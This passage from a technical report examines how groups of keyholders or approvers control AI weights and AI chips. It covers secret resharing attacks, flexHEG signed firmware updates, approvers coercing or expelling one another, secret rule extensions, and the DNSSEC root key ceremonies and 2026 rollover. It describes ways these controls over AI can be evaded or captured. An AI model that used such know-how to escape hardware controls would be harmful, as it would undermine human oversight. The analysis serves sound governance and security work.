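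A refresh can also fail if one keyholder deletes its old share before the others have accepted their updates. Suppose a dishonest keyholder 3 sends a correct update to keyholder 1 and a faulty one to keyholder 2. Keyholder 1 switches to 14 and deletes its old share, while keyholder 2 rejects the update and keeps 11. Together they now get 2 × 14 − 11 = 17, which counts as 0, instead of the secret. If keyholder 3 also discards its shares, nobody can recover the secret. If it keeps both its old and new shares, it can recover the secret with either of the others, but they cannot do so without it, so keyholder 3 has a veto even though any two of the three were meant to be able to act.

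In 2020, Aumasson and Shlomovits reported a flaw of this general kind, in which one participant in a resharing could destroy a key. The fix is for everyone to confirm that the new shares work before anyone deletes an old one. The protocol by Herzberg and colleagues already had a similar step, in which the servers broadcast signed acceptances before replacing their shares. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel described attacks on other proactive schemes and changes that resist them, so a security proof for the basic method does not guarantee that every published version is safe.

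Schultz found a danger for keyholders who are out of contact while the others reshare. Suppose an attacker has two shares in a group of seven with a threshold of three, and cuts keyholder 7 off from the network. The rest move the secret to a new group, and the honest ones delete their old shares. The attacker then breaks into two more of the old keyholders. They no longer have their shares but can still sign messages, so the attacker can stage a second resharing in which four members of the old group appear to take part. Keyholder 7, unaware of the first resharing, joins in and gives the attacker a third share.

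Schultz's defence uses signing keys that change at the end of each period, so nobody can later produce a signature for an earlier period. The human equivalent of the threat would be a keyholder who lands after a long flight to find a convincing request from former colleagues.

### Why removal depends on deletion

Refreshing the shares lets a group exclude a keyholder who refuses to delete their old one. For example, five of seven keyholders, with a threshold of five, could expel the other two by resharing the secret among themselves. The expelled pair would still have their old shares, but would need three more to recover the secret. If at least three of the five who stay have deleted theirs, at most four old shares are left, which is too few.

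In general, n − k + 1 of the old keyholders, no matter which, must honestly delete their shares to stop a former quorum from coming back. It takes the same number of keyholders to block an action.

The method fails when the people being removed form a quorum. If all seven keyholders finish their terms and hand over to seven successors, nobody in the new group can make the old shares useless. Unless at least three of the seven former keyholders delete their shares, five of them can meet years later and recover the secret, even if the successors have set a threshold of seven out of seven.

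A low threshold makes expulsion even less reliable. If any three of seven keyholders can act, three could reshare the secret among themselves and declare the other four expelled. The four would still have enough old shares to recover the secret or form a rival group. Two groups would then control the same weights, each with mathematically valid shares. A threshold of more than half prevents such a split, because any group large enough to reshare leaves too few keyholders outside it to recover the secret.

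Departing keyholders may also pass their shares on. In *An Efficient Method for Realizing Contractions of Access Structures in Cloud Storage*, Feng and Zhang (2023) use such transfers for stored data that is losing value. The data's owner can close some of the servers and distribute their shares to the remaining ones, so that customers need to contact fewer servers. For a group that guards AI weights, the same step would weaken protection. Suppose it takes five of seven keyholders to reconstruct the secret. If two leave and give their shares to everyone who stays, any three of the remaining five can reconstruct it.

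Honest keyholders can also fail to delete their shares. A share is a short number, and a routine backup of a keyholder's computer may keep a copy of it for years.

Even perfect deletion affects only future access to the secret. In most plans for splitting AI weights, the secret is the key to an encrypted copy of the model. Somebody has to decrypt the model to run it, and the weights are then usable in a data centre. If a former quorum or a technician copied them at that point, neither resharing the secret nor changing the key can remove that copy.

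### New keys, sealed shares and proof of deletion

The simplest remedy is for the group to generate a new key, encrypt the weights again, split the new key among the new keyholders and destroy the old encrypted copy. Former keyholders can still recover the old key, but it is useless unless one of them kept a copy of the old file. The group therefore has to ensure that old copies of the encrypted weights are deleted, rather than old shares. That may be an improvement, since the weights of a large model are much harder to copy unnoticed than a share, and guards can watch the few places that store them. But unless the encryption method allows the key to be changed without decrypting the weights, some machine has to decrypt them during the change, and whoever operates that machine could keep them.

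*PROPYLA* (Geihs, Karvelas and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for storing records that must stay confidential for decades. Instead of storing an encrypted file, the system splits the data themselves into shares and refreshes the shares regularly. Once an attacker has copied an encrypted file, nobody can strengthen the protection on that copy, and the attacker can wait for faster computers or better methods to break it.

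A project could do the same with AI weights. In Shamir's scheme each share is about as large as the secret, so nine keyholders would each need to store a file the size of the model. This would be expensive, but a departing keyholder could no longer copy a share onto a slip of paper and take it with them. If a quorum of keyholders kept their files, they could still reconstruct the weights.

If a share never leaves a tamper-resistant device, a keyholder can use it but cannot copy it, and loses it by returning the device. Herzberg and colleagues first make a comparable assumption about the private keys that their servers use to communicate, which is that an intruder can use such a key as a "black-box" but cannot learn or change it. They call the assumption strong and later drop it, replacing the protected keys with keys that the servers renew in every period.

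This works with a split secret only if each device computes its part of the answer internally, as the servers in Sharma and Srivastava's protocol do. If the devices gave out their shares whenever the group wanted to assemble the secret, anyone watching could record the shares the first time. Even when the devices compute internally, they don't protect what they jointly produce, such as a decrypted model.

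The third possibility is attested deletion, in which a device signs a statement that it has erased its share. The statement can show that the device no longer has the share, but not that nobody wrote it down earlier. Attestation therefore gives little assurance if a person has seen the share, but much more if a sealed device generated it and never released it. If sealed devices hold the shares and attest to deleting them, the successors have to trust the manufacturer and anyone who can change the devices' software, rather than the departing keyholders. If all the keyholders use the same model of device, one company may be able to extract every share, which would reduce the effective threshold to one.

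For a group that expects to replace its keyholders regularly, the most robust approach is probably to use sealed shares from the start, create a new key at each major change of membership, and closely control who can reach the encrypted weights. This still leaves decrypted copies unprotected, and the group also has to make decisions that are outside the scope of any sharing protocol.

### Who orders a resharing

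A resharing protocol ensures that the new shares encode the old secret, that a group smaller than the threshold learns nothing about it, and, in the verifiable versions, that honest participants can detect incorrectly dealt shares. The list of new keyholders is an input to the protocol. In Schultz's thesis, the list comes from a "user" outside the protocol, which may be a person or a management program. This user also sets the threshold and the length of each period, and decides which machines belong to the system.

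Schultz gives sensible reasons for changing the threshold. A newly discovered vulnerability in Windows might make it wise to require more shares for a while, and a patch might later make it safe to require fewer. A company that runs all the servers can reasonably let an administrator decide this, but if the keyholders are rivals, the same arrangement gives the administrator control. If honest servers reshare whenever the administrator tells them to, the administrator can have them send the secret to a new group of the administrator's own machines. The effective threshold is then one, since the administrator can do this without any corrupt keyholders.

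In the scheme by Herzberg and colleagues, the "system management" reboots suspicious servers, installs the correct programs and distributes the public keys that servers use to recognise each other. They call the trust this requires minimal, since management never sees a secret. Management could still take over, because a manager who distributes a false public key for a rebooted server can receive the share of the secret that the other servers restore to it. A manager who did this for enough servers in one period would learn the secret.

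The same question comes up when a thief has stolen a server's communication key. At each refresh, a server signs its new key with the previous one. If the thief also signs a new key with the stolen one, the other servers receive two valid announcements in the same server's name. They know that something is wrong, but they can't tell from the signatures which announcement is genuine. Management has to reboot the server and have the others accept a fresh key. Among states, somebody would have to decide which of two people claiming to represent a government is the real keyholder.

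Each keyholder could control its own software and refuse to reshare without an order that names the new group and its threshold and is signed by at least k current keyholders. This would keep the amendment rule as strict as the mathematics of secret sharing allows. An administrator could then propose a change but not carry it out. The protocols do not include this requirement, so the keyholders would have to agree on it before the first dispute.

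They would also need to agree on how much notice to give. Schultz suggests choosing new members from machines that have only recently joined, or keeping their names secret until just before the new period begins, so that attackers have no time to target them. But keyholders who fear a takeover want to know the successors' names early enough to object. A time delay would have to come before the resharing, because once the old keyholders have deleted their shares, only the new group can move the secret back.

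## Chips that obey only jointly signed rules

A keyholder is much easier to replace when a device checks signatures against a list than when the keyholders share a split secret, because nobody has to delete an old share. But whoever may change the list has a lot of power.

The most detailed design of this kind for AI is in three linked reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA and published in April 2025. The overview by Petrie and colleagues describes two additions to an AI chip. A guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass through and block whatever the current rules forbid. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. If someone tries to break in, it wipes their secret keys and can ruin the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

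The rules might stop any run above a certain size unless the model passes safety tests during training. Such rules will go out of date as AI changes, so the processor has to accept new ones long after the chip leaves the factory.

### Counting signatures on an update

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, outline the check as a short program. It takes four inputs: the update, the signatures that came with it, a list of authorised signers, and the number k of signatures required. The update is a file of firmware, the low-level software that runs the processor. For each signer, the list gives a name and a public key, which lets anyone check that signer's signatures but not forge them. The program then works as follows:

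1. It computes a hash of the update, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It starts an empty tally of valid signers.
3. It takes the signatures one at a time, and skips any whose signer is not on the list or is already in the tally.
4. It looks up the signer's public key and checks the signature against the hash. If they match, the signer joins the tally.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the tally reaches k. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

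Suppose the rule requires signatures from five of seven approvers, and an update arrives with six signatures. One is from a stranger, two are from the same approver and three are from three other approvers. Only four approvers have signed, so the chip rejects the update.

The program identifies duplicates by name, not by key, so someone whose public key was listed under two names could sign under both and count twice. Petrie and Aarne offer only an outline, and a finished version could easily check for this, but the gap shows how closely the approvers would have to read any new list before signing it.

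### When an update can rewrite the list

Petrie and Aarne point out that an update can change the list of signers or the logic that counts them. The program reads only the file's fingerprint, so it requires the same k signatures for an update that fixes a small bug as for one that removes an approver. Changes to the signers or the counting logic therefore follow the same rule as any other update, unless the designers deliberately create a separate one.

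With a threshold of five out of seven, five approvers could sign an update that lowers the threshold to three. Any three could then sign another update that replaces the other four. Three approvers cannot take control this way unless five first agree to lower the threshold, but those five may not think through what three could then do.

Petrie and Aarne do suggest a way to separate them, which is to require different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update. For example, updating the whole system could require a supermajority, and changing a few settings within a fixed range could require a smaller majority. Designers could likewise set a higher threshold for changing the list of signers. The chip would have to store the list and k apart from the ordinary rules, where updates to those rules could not access them. The code that counts the signatures needs the same protection, because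 a group that can replace it can make it ignore the list.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which the manufacturer loads the approvers' public keys into each chip during assembly. Someone who corrupted the factory could also change the approvers, without any signatures, by loading other keys. Aarne and Petrie therefore want representatives of each major bloc in the factories, random allocation of finished chips to customers, and close examination of perhaps one chip in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one chip from a compromised batch of 1,000, but less than a 10% chance with a batch of 100. Even a small batch could matter, because a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the protected system.

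### Unanimity or a vote

In the basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie recommend, every approver has to sign every update. The approvers would be a few major states or groups of states, each with a veto. This makes it hard for any of them to use the chips for its own political ends, since the rules change only when they all agree about a danger.

The drawback is that the rules can't change in response to a danger until the approver least worried about it agrees. Adding approvers protects better against abuse but slows agreement, and the least worried member of a larger group will usually be even less worried. States outside the group would also have little reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the smaller of these states could share a seat as one approver.

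Unanimity is most dangerous if one approver secretly finds a way around the rules on its own chips. That approver could then veto any fix while the rules still bound everyone else. Aarne and Petrie say this possibility is worrying enough that it might make enforced rules unacceptable to key states.

They use a simple model of two rival blocs to estimate when a bloc would gain by breaking an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it is worth nothing. A race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe, which is worth nothing to either bloc. If p is the first defector's chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × p, which is better than keeping the agreement only when p is above about 74%.

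Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection would usually keep p below that level. But they concede that enforced rules could raise p, because the other side would need time to free its own chips. Under unanimity, the other side could not free them with a legitimate update, because the defector would have to sign it. The result also depends heavily on the assumed value of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, defection is worthwhile whenever p is above about 56%.

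The alternative is a k-of-n vote, in which states might have different numbers of votes and large companies might bargain for some. No single party could block a repair, but a majority could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, perhaps to make that state share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect every major state to insist on enough votes to block updates on its own, which would bring back the vetoes.

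They say n − k votes can block an update that needs k of n votes to pass, but blocking takes n − k + 1. If an update needs 67 of 100 votes, the other states can outvote a state with 33, so it needs 34 for a veto. In a negotiation over voting weights, that one vote would determine whether a state could be expelled.

Aarne and Petrie also see an argument for giving up the veto. A supermajority could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful, and states might agree to this if none of them could tell in advance which state it would be.

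### Rules that expire

A signed update has no effect on a chip whose owner never installs it, so each update expires after a set time, three months in Aarne and Petrie's example. A clock inside the device measures the time, and once the update expires, the chip stops working until its owner installs a newer version. Early versions might last only a month so that the approvers could fix bugs quickly.

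The approvers could instead ask owners to prove which version their chips run, and threaten to retaliate against anyone who updates late. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could then wait to update until all the others had, and be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid.

Petrie and Aarne describe a related method, in which a chip needs a new licence at regular intervals and each licence sets the oldest version that may still run. Licences can arrive by any channel, so the method also works for chips with no internet connection. Licences that expire sooner bring new rules into force faster but make more work for data centre operators.

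If every update needed every signature and nothing else could keep the chips running, any one approver could stop them all by refusing to sign until the current version expired. Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version.

If one signature is enough for an extension, nobody can hold the others to ransom. But an approver could then sign a strict new update in public and secretly extend the old version for some of its own data centres. The chips there would have no way to detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies, each with a drawback:

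- **More signatures for an extension.** This makes secret extensions harder, but it brings back the ransom problem.
- **Proof from each chip of the version it runs.** A state could claim that the chips it has not updated were lost in transit.
- **Sealed signing devices.** Each approver's private key would sit in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. The details still need research.

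They also consider accepting the ransom problem. Developing frontier AI affects everyone, so perhaps it should continue only while every major party consents. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips used for research, not those that run finished models.

Expiry protects the approvers only if they keep the lifetimes short. Each update sets its own lifetime, so approvers who sign one that lasts fifty years cannot let it lapse sooner.

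### Three approvers

Suppose there are three approvers, A, B and C. If an update needs all three signatures, A and B cannot remove C from the list, because that update would also need C's signature. If two signatures are enough, A and B can sign a new list that drops C or replaces C with an ally.

Requiring unanimity for updates protects C less well if two signatures are enough to extend the current rules. Suppose A and B draft an update that removes C, and C refuses to sign it. The current rules expire in three months. A and B announce that they will not extend them, and C cannot extend them alone. Aarne and Petrie recognise that two of three approvers could make demands on the third in this way.

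A and B could carry out this threat without stopping their own chips, even though those chips need an extension too. An extension is only a signed file, so A and B could sign one in private, install it on their own chips and keep it from C. C would then have to choose between signing its own removal and losing the use of its AI chips.

| Signatures for an update | Signatures for an extension | Can two approvers remove the third? | Refusals that stop every chip | Approvers needed to keep old rules running in secret |
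|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | No | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | Only by cutting off its chips until it agrees | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | No | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns always add up to four, so the designers cannot make both a shutdown and a secret extension harder by changing the number of signatures for an extension. There is no row with two signatures for an update and three for an extension, because two approvers could get around the three-signature requirement by signing an update that changes only the expiry date.

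### Limits that no update can change

Some proposals would prevent the approvers from deciding certain matters. One such proposal is a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of rules that a chip falls back on when its current rules expire. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline might always allow small groups of chips to run anything, since people with bad intentions could get that much computing power elsewhere. It might also allow particular tasks that some authority has signed as safe, such as running a well-tested model.

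With a generous baseline, C could refuse the demands of A and B, let its rules expire and continue most of its ordinary work. Aarne and Petrie think this could make extensions unnecessary and voting without vetoes more acceptable, but they doubt that a major state would agree to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

The baseline is also difficult to get right. If it allows too much, the approvers can no longer control what matters, and if it allows too little, it protects nobody. Any security flaw in it may be permanent, because the approvers cannot force owners to replace it. The set of authorities whose signatures it accepts could be permanent too, so an authority that had long since lost the others' trust might still be able to declare tasks safe on every chip.

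In David "davidad" Dalrymple's more ambitious original concept for flexHEG, the rules would restrict all later rules, so that no update could, for example, make chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible for at least the first versions. It would need a formal language for writing rules, exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor", and a permanent layer of firmware that was correct from the start. They also doubt that people with the power to set rules would limit that power.

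A limit on changing the approvers might be easier to define than a limit on backdoors. The permanent layer could store the list of approvers and reject any update that removes one without that approver's signature. It would only have to compare two lists and check a signature, not interpret what a computation is for. C could then keep its place even if ordinary updates needed only two signatures. But A and B could still write rules that hurt C, and an approver who had lost its key could never be replaced, because it could not sign its own removal.

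The last proposal of this kind is a ratchet, which lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. According to Aarne and Petrie, the approvers could achieve this just by leaving updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. This would protect owners from new burdens, but the approvers could not respond to new dangers or make anyone install a security fix.

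Aarne and Petrie can imagine a ratchet being used after a serious AI accident. The first rules would forbid almost all large computations, and later updates would add exceptions for those that had proved safe. Better algorithms might eventually make computations below the original size limit dangerous too, but the ratchet would then prevent the approvers from lowering the limit.

A ratchet does not determine who the approvers are. An update that removes C from the list of approvers would not forbid any computation that was previously allowed, so it could pass a test that covers only what chips may do. Voluntary installation would protect C, because C could keep the old list on its own chips by never updating them.

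### Lost keys, mergers and splits

Aarne and Petrie's analysis of rule updates contains no procedure for replacing an approver that loses its key, splits into two states or becomes part of another state. The outcome in these cases depends on the number of signatures required.

When an update needs all three signatures, a lost key does more lasting damage than a copied one. If a thief copies C's key, C can still join A and B in signing an update that replaces it. Until they do, the thief can supply C's signature but not the other two. If C loses its only copy, no update can ever get all three signatures, not even one that gives C a new key. A and B could keep the chips running if two signatures are enough for an extension, but nobody could change the rules or fix a bug.

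If two signatures are enough for an update, A and B can give C a new key. Because they decide which key counts as C's, they could give C's place to somebody else.

Backup copies would prevent most losses, but they conflict with the sealed signing devices described above. Two devices with the same key could each sign a different version under the same serial number, unless they shared a counter. Petrie and Aarne note that proving an approver had not signed an update would probably require evidence from every device that contains the approver's key.

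An approver could instead split its key among several officials, whose devices would sign jointly without assembling the whole key. A group of small states that shared a seat could do the same, and issue new shares of the key whenever its membership changed. The public key would stay the same, so the chips would not need an update. The other approvers would therefore have no say in who joined the group, and might not notice if one large member came to control it.

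If A absorbed B, it would have two of the three keys. C could still veto updates if they required all three signatures. But if two were enough, A could write the rules alone, because the chips would still count two signers and accept the update.

If C split into two states, its vote would go to whichever one had the signing device. Under unanimity, that state could block the other from getting a key. With a threshold of two, A and B could choose between the two states. A treaty could specify who inherits C's vote, but someone would still have to sign an update to put the treaty into effect.

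### Chips that still have the old list

Every chip stores its own copy of the list of approvers, so a removed approver loses its power one chip at a time. Suppose A, B and C must all sign, and they agree to replace C with D. Each chip requires signatures from A, B and C until it installs this update, and from A, B and D afterwards.

A chip that missed the handover update cannot skip to the next one, which only A, B and D have signed, because it would accept only two of the three signatures. Its owner has to install the handover update first. If the chip has been in a warehouse for a year, that update has probably expired, and the designers have to decide whether the chip may still install it to reach the newer one. C could instead also sign later updates, but then old chips would still depend on an approver that had left.

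C could also keep old chips from ever changing over. If an extension needs two signatures, C and A could keep extending the old rules on those chips without B or D. If it needs only one, C could do this alone. The three-month lifetime therefore ends C's influence only if C cannot get enough signatures from the old list.

The danger is greater when two signatures are enough for an update. After A and B expel C, A could sign a rival update with C for all the chips that still have the old list. Some chips would then follow A and B, and others A and C, each group with properly signed rules. Rollback protection, which stops a chip from returning to an earlier version, would not prevent this, because the chips that accept the rival update never installed the first one.

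Licences that require a minimum version number could force old chips to update, but only if C cannot issue licences. The approvers would therefore have to remove C from the list of licence issuers too, and old chips would still hold a copy of that list with C on it.

The gradual changeover gives an expelled approver some time. C could keep the old rules on its own chips until those rules expired, and use those weeks to negotiate or look for another supply of chips. States that can make their own chips can also leave the system gradually by producing chips without a guarantee processor, but expulsion could be much more serious for states that can't.

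Petrie and colleagues also describe a scheme with no approvers. A chip owner could bind its chips to certain rules for a fixed period, with no way to cancel early, on the understanding that rivals do the same. Everyone would renew well before the period ended, so the others would have warning if someone meant to stop. Nobody could be expelled, because there would be no list of approvers, but any party could leave when its commitment ran out.

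### Signatures every week

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a simpler scheme in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all sign once a week. Buterin wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare. He would use the scheme only if liability rules proved too weak.

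In Buterin's scheme, the three bodies would approve continued operation rather than new rules, so any one of them could stop all the hardware within about a week by refusing. A veto in the flexHEG design has the opposite effect, because an approver who refuses to sign an update keeps the old rules in place as long as enough others extend them. Buterin's scheme suits an emergency brake, but a lost key would stop the hardware just as a deliberate refusal would.

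Buterin's scheme prevents the selective ransom that A and B could use against C. The signatures would not be tied to particular devices, so nobody could authorise one machine without authorising all of them. He adds that the hardware could require a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. If extensions of flexHEG rules required the same proof, A and B could not keep an extension to themselves.

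His description of the chip specifies who signs and how often, but not how to replace a body that dissolves or loses its key. If the three public keys are permanent, the end of one organisation could shut down the hardware for good. If they can be changed, whoever has that power could install three keys of their own and then decide alone whether the hardware runs. The member states that appoint the heads of the three bodies would also have some of this power.

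*Governable AI*, by Wang and colleagues, is more specific about signing. Each signer has a USB key with a cryptographic chip that generates the private key and never releases it. To approve new rules, the signer plugs the USB key into an offline terminal, which computes a hash of the rules and has the chip sign it. Someone then copies the rules and the signature to the controller, which checks the version number and the signature before loading the rules. The copying needs no secure channel, because the check would expose any tampering.

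Wang and colleagues tested the controller with altered files, and it rejected them. They also give a formal proof that even an infinitely intelligent AI could not break the protection without a physical attack, provided that the cryptography holds and people have written adequate rules. However, both the signing demonstration and the proof use one private key for each thing to be signed. They describe the M-of-N version in two sentences, as an optional extra.

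The paper compares M-of-N signing to a vote by a parliamentary majority. But a parliament gets new members at every election, and the paper contains no procedure for replacing a signer or changing M or N. It leaves protocols for updating the rules to future work. A private key can never leave its USB key, so a member who loses the device also loses the ability to sign.

The most direct way to give a new parliament signing power would be to issue new controller software containing its public keys. Whoever holds the separate key that signs this software would have to sign an update after every election, and could refuse to recognise the result.

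## How the internet's root keys and software signing keys are replaced

When each chip stores its own list of signers, a chip that misses an update keeps accepting signatures from signers who have left. Two systems in daily use have the same problem on a much larger scale. The domain name system, which turns internet names into addresses, has twice replaced the key on which all its signatures depend, most recently on 11 October 2026. It relies on long waits and one trusted organisation to make the change. The Update Framework, a scheme for distributing software securely, replaces its signers by issuing a new list with signatures from both the outgoing and the incoming keyholders.

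### What the root key does

To open a website, a computer asks a resolver, a program usually run by an internet provider or employer, for the numerical address behind the site's name. The resolver works down a tree of names, in which the root points to .org and .org points to each site below it. Resolvers originally had no way to tell a real answer from a forged one. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions, adds signatures to the answers, and each level of the tree signs a record that identifies the keys of the level below. A resolver therefore needs to trust only the root key in advance.

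Two organisations divide the work of signing the root. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit body ICANN, keeps the root key and uses it only to sign a short list of keys. Verisign, an American company, has a working key on that list and uses it to sign the contents of the root. PTI publishes some of its rules under the older name for its work, the IANA functions. Anyone who could secretly use the root key could add a false working key to the list and forge answers for any name, at least for victims whose traffic they could intercept.

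In 2008, the US government asked for comments on several ways to sign the internet's root zone. One option, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have divided the root key among several organisations. The design that ICANN and Verisign put into service in 2010 instead keeps the whole key with one organisation and gives outsiders the means to activate it.

### Keyholders in seventeen countries

PTI keeps the root key in hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign with a key but release it only as an encrypted backup. The modules are in two guarded facilities in the United States. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 volunteer keyholders from 17 countries: seven crypto officers for each facility and seven recovery key share holders. Twelve more people are in reserve.

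A crypto officer keeps the physical key to a safe deposit box that holds a smart card. The box is inside a safe at PTI's facility. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven officers' cards to activate a module. It also sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card and prints it, so security depends on who can reach the cards.

The recovery key share holders are needed only if every module fails. PTI could then restore the root key from an encrypted backup, but it would need another key to decrypt the backup. That key is split into seven shares, and five are needed to rebuild it. The holders keep their shares on smart cards in places they control.

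The officers cannot use the root key without PTI. According to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), using the key takes at least seven people: three officers, a ceremony administrator, a witness and two people who can open the safes. PTI estimates that if 5% of the people in these roles are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million.

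Much of that safety comes from the four insiders. If each of seven officers has the same 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three of them are is about one in 270. PTI's calculation also assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others', which would be wrong if the body that appoints them all were looking for compliant people.

### Who appoints and dismisses them

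IANA appoints the trusted community representatives and also keeps the modules. Its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* allows anyone outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign to volunteer. IANA looks for people with integrity, sound judgement and some knowledge of the domain name system, and for a wide spread of countries and cultures across the group. It runs background checks and publishes the names of the people it selects, but keeps its discussions of candidates confidential.

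IANA can dismiss an officer who does not attend at least one ceremony a year, and can retire any officer after five years. It retires at most one long-serving officer per regular ceremony, normally starting with the one who has served longest. Each facility holds two ceremonies a year, so replacing three of a facility's seven officers this way would take at least a year. This helps guard against a sudden takeover, but IANA wrote the rule and decides the timetable.

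IANA replaced all seven officers at the eastern facility between 2022 and 2025, and four of the seven at the western one. Three of the recovery key share holders have served since 2010. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, held another share until his death in 2021, and David Lawrence replaced him in 2022. Recovery takes only five shares, so it was still possible while the seat was empty.

Departing keyholders hand their credentials to their successors at a final ceremony, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. Recovery key share holders must also prove every year that their card is still in safe custody, and bring it in every five years for testing or an update. Because the card stores the share, PTI can replace one holder by having the card handed over, without resharing the secret, provided that nobody has extracted the share.

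The keyholders have no vote on the rules. A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives, the Policy Management Authority, must approve any change to the policy that contains the thresholds. PTI invites the public to propose amendments to its practice statement, but the committee decides which ones to adopt. If the committee thinks an amendment is needed immediately to stop a security breach, the amendment takes effect as soon as the committee publishes it.

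Even if the policy changed, the modules would still require three cards. However, PTI can create a new root key in a new module, and its emergency procedures allow it to do so without any volunteers.

| Action | Volunteers needed | Others who must agree or take part |
|---|---|---|
| Sign with the root key | 3 of 7 crypto officers | 4 insiders |
| Restore the root key from its backup | 5 of 7 recovery key share holders | At least 3 insiders, to reach the encrypted copy |
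| Appoint or dismiss a volunteer | None | IANA |
| Change the thresholds in the policy | None | Policy Management Authority |
| Create a temporary root key after a theft | None | Policy Management Authority and PTI's executives |

### How resolvers learn to trust a new key

A new root key is useless until resolvers trust it. Most of them can learn about it automatically, by a method that engineers call RFC 5011. A complete rotation, or "rollover", has five steps:

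1. PTI creates the new key at a ceremony and copies it to both facilities.
2. It publishes the new key in the root beside the old one. The old key signs the list that contains them both, and so vouches for the new one.
3. A resolver that sees the new key for 30 days, always with a valid signature on the list, adds it to the keys it trusts.
4. On a date that ICANN has announced well in advance, the new key takes over the signing.
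5. PTI marks the old key as revoked, using a signature from that key, and resolvers stop trusting it.

The 30-day wait makes a stolen key harder to exploit. A thief could use the stolen key to sign a list containing their own key, but would have to keep sending that list to a resolver for a month. If the resolver received a genuine list without the thief's key in that time, the wait would start over. PTI would also have a month to notice the theft and revoke the stolen key.

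If resolvers trust only one key, revoking it leaves them unable to verify any signatures, so it helps if they already trust a successor. IANA planned a standby period of nearly two years for KSK-2024, the newest root key.

### Two rotations and an abandoned key

The first rotation was scheduled for October 2017, according to Wessels and Arends (2026), who work for Verisign and ICANN. In the preceding months, some resolvers had begun to report which root keys they trusted, but the reports were contradictory. Some listed keys that had never been in the root, and others alternated between the new key and the old one. ICANN postponed the rotation for a year to investigate. It also used the time to contact developers who had not added the new key to their software and operators who did not seem to be using it. The rotation went ahead in October 2018 with only a few disruptions.

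ICANN then planned to rotate the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted this plan. In 2023 PTI created another key but had to retire it, because the supplier was ending support for the old modules and the key would have outlasted them. PTI bought modules from a different manufacturer and created KSK-2024 in them. The supplier's support period therefore determined which key the internet would use, although the supplier held no key and had no vote.

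KSK-2024 appeared in the root zone in January 2025. The share of resolvers that reported trusting it rose sharply in February, after the 30-day waiting period, and passed 95% after about 500 days. Adoption before the 2018 rotation followed almost the same curve. These percentages cover only resolvers that send reports and do not show how many people use each resolver.

About 3.5% of the reporting sources still listed the 2010 root key seven years after PTI revoked it in 2019. A chip that still accepts a departed approver would pose a similar problem. PTI limits the danger by destroying the private half of an old key. Under the policy, PTI keeps a replaced key for 30 days and must then destroy it at the next ceremony at each site.

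### The change of October 2026

KSK-2024 replaced the 2017 key as the signing key on 11 October 2026. The early evidence on the effects of this change comes from spot checks and reports of trouble, and does not include a measured failure rate. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned. ICANN had heard that some systems were affected and was investigating. It intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

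Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter article, gave more detail on the first two days. Google's and Cloudflare's large public resolvers were checking answers successfully. By Tuesday morning, nobody on a mailing list where network operators discuss disruptions had reported trouble with the new key. One administrator wrote in a forum for the Zimbra mail server that machines with Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, so emails were stuck. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key.

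Resolvers may keep the old signed list in memory for up to two days, so some failures could have appeared only after these checks. ICANN's announcement on the fourth day is better evidence that nothing large had broken, though ICANN was judging its own work. The router's owner is a good example of who gets hurt, having depended on the manufacturer to supply the new key and been able only to switch off the signature checks or find another resolver.

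### Ceremonies without travel

The COVID-19 pandemic kept PTI's keyholders from attending ceremonies in person. Wessels and Arends recall that remote attendance had to replace in-person ceremonies in 2021 and that normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022.

PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) contains the current exceptions. If officers cannot attend and there is no time to postpone, they can send their physical keys to PTI by courier in tamper-evident packaging. If that fails, PTI can drill open the safe deposit boxes. It can also make extra signatures at one ceremony to cover a longer period. PTI added this option in April 2020, and the executives of PTI, ICANN and Verisign must all approve its use.

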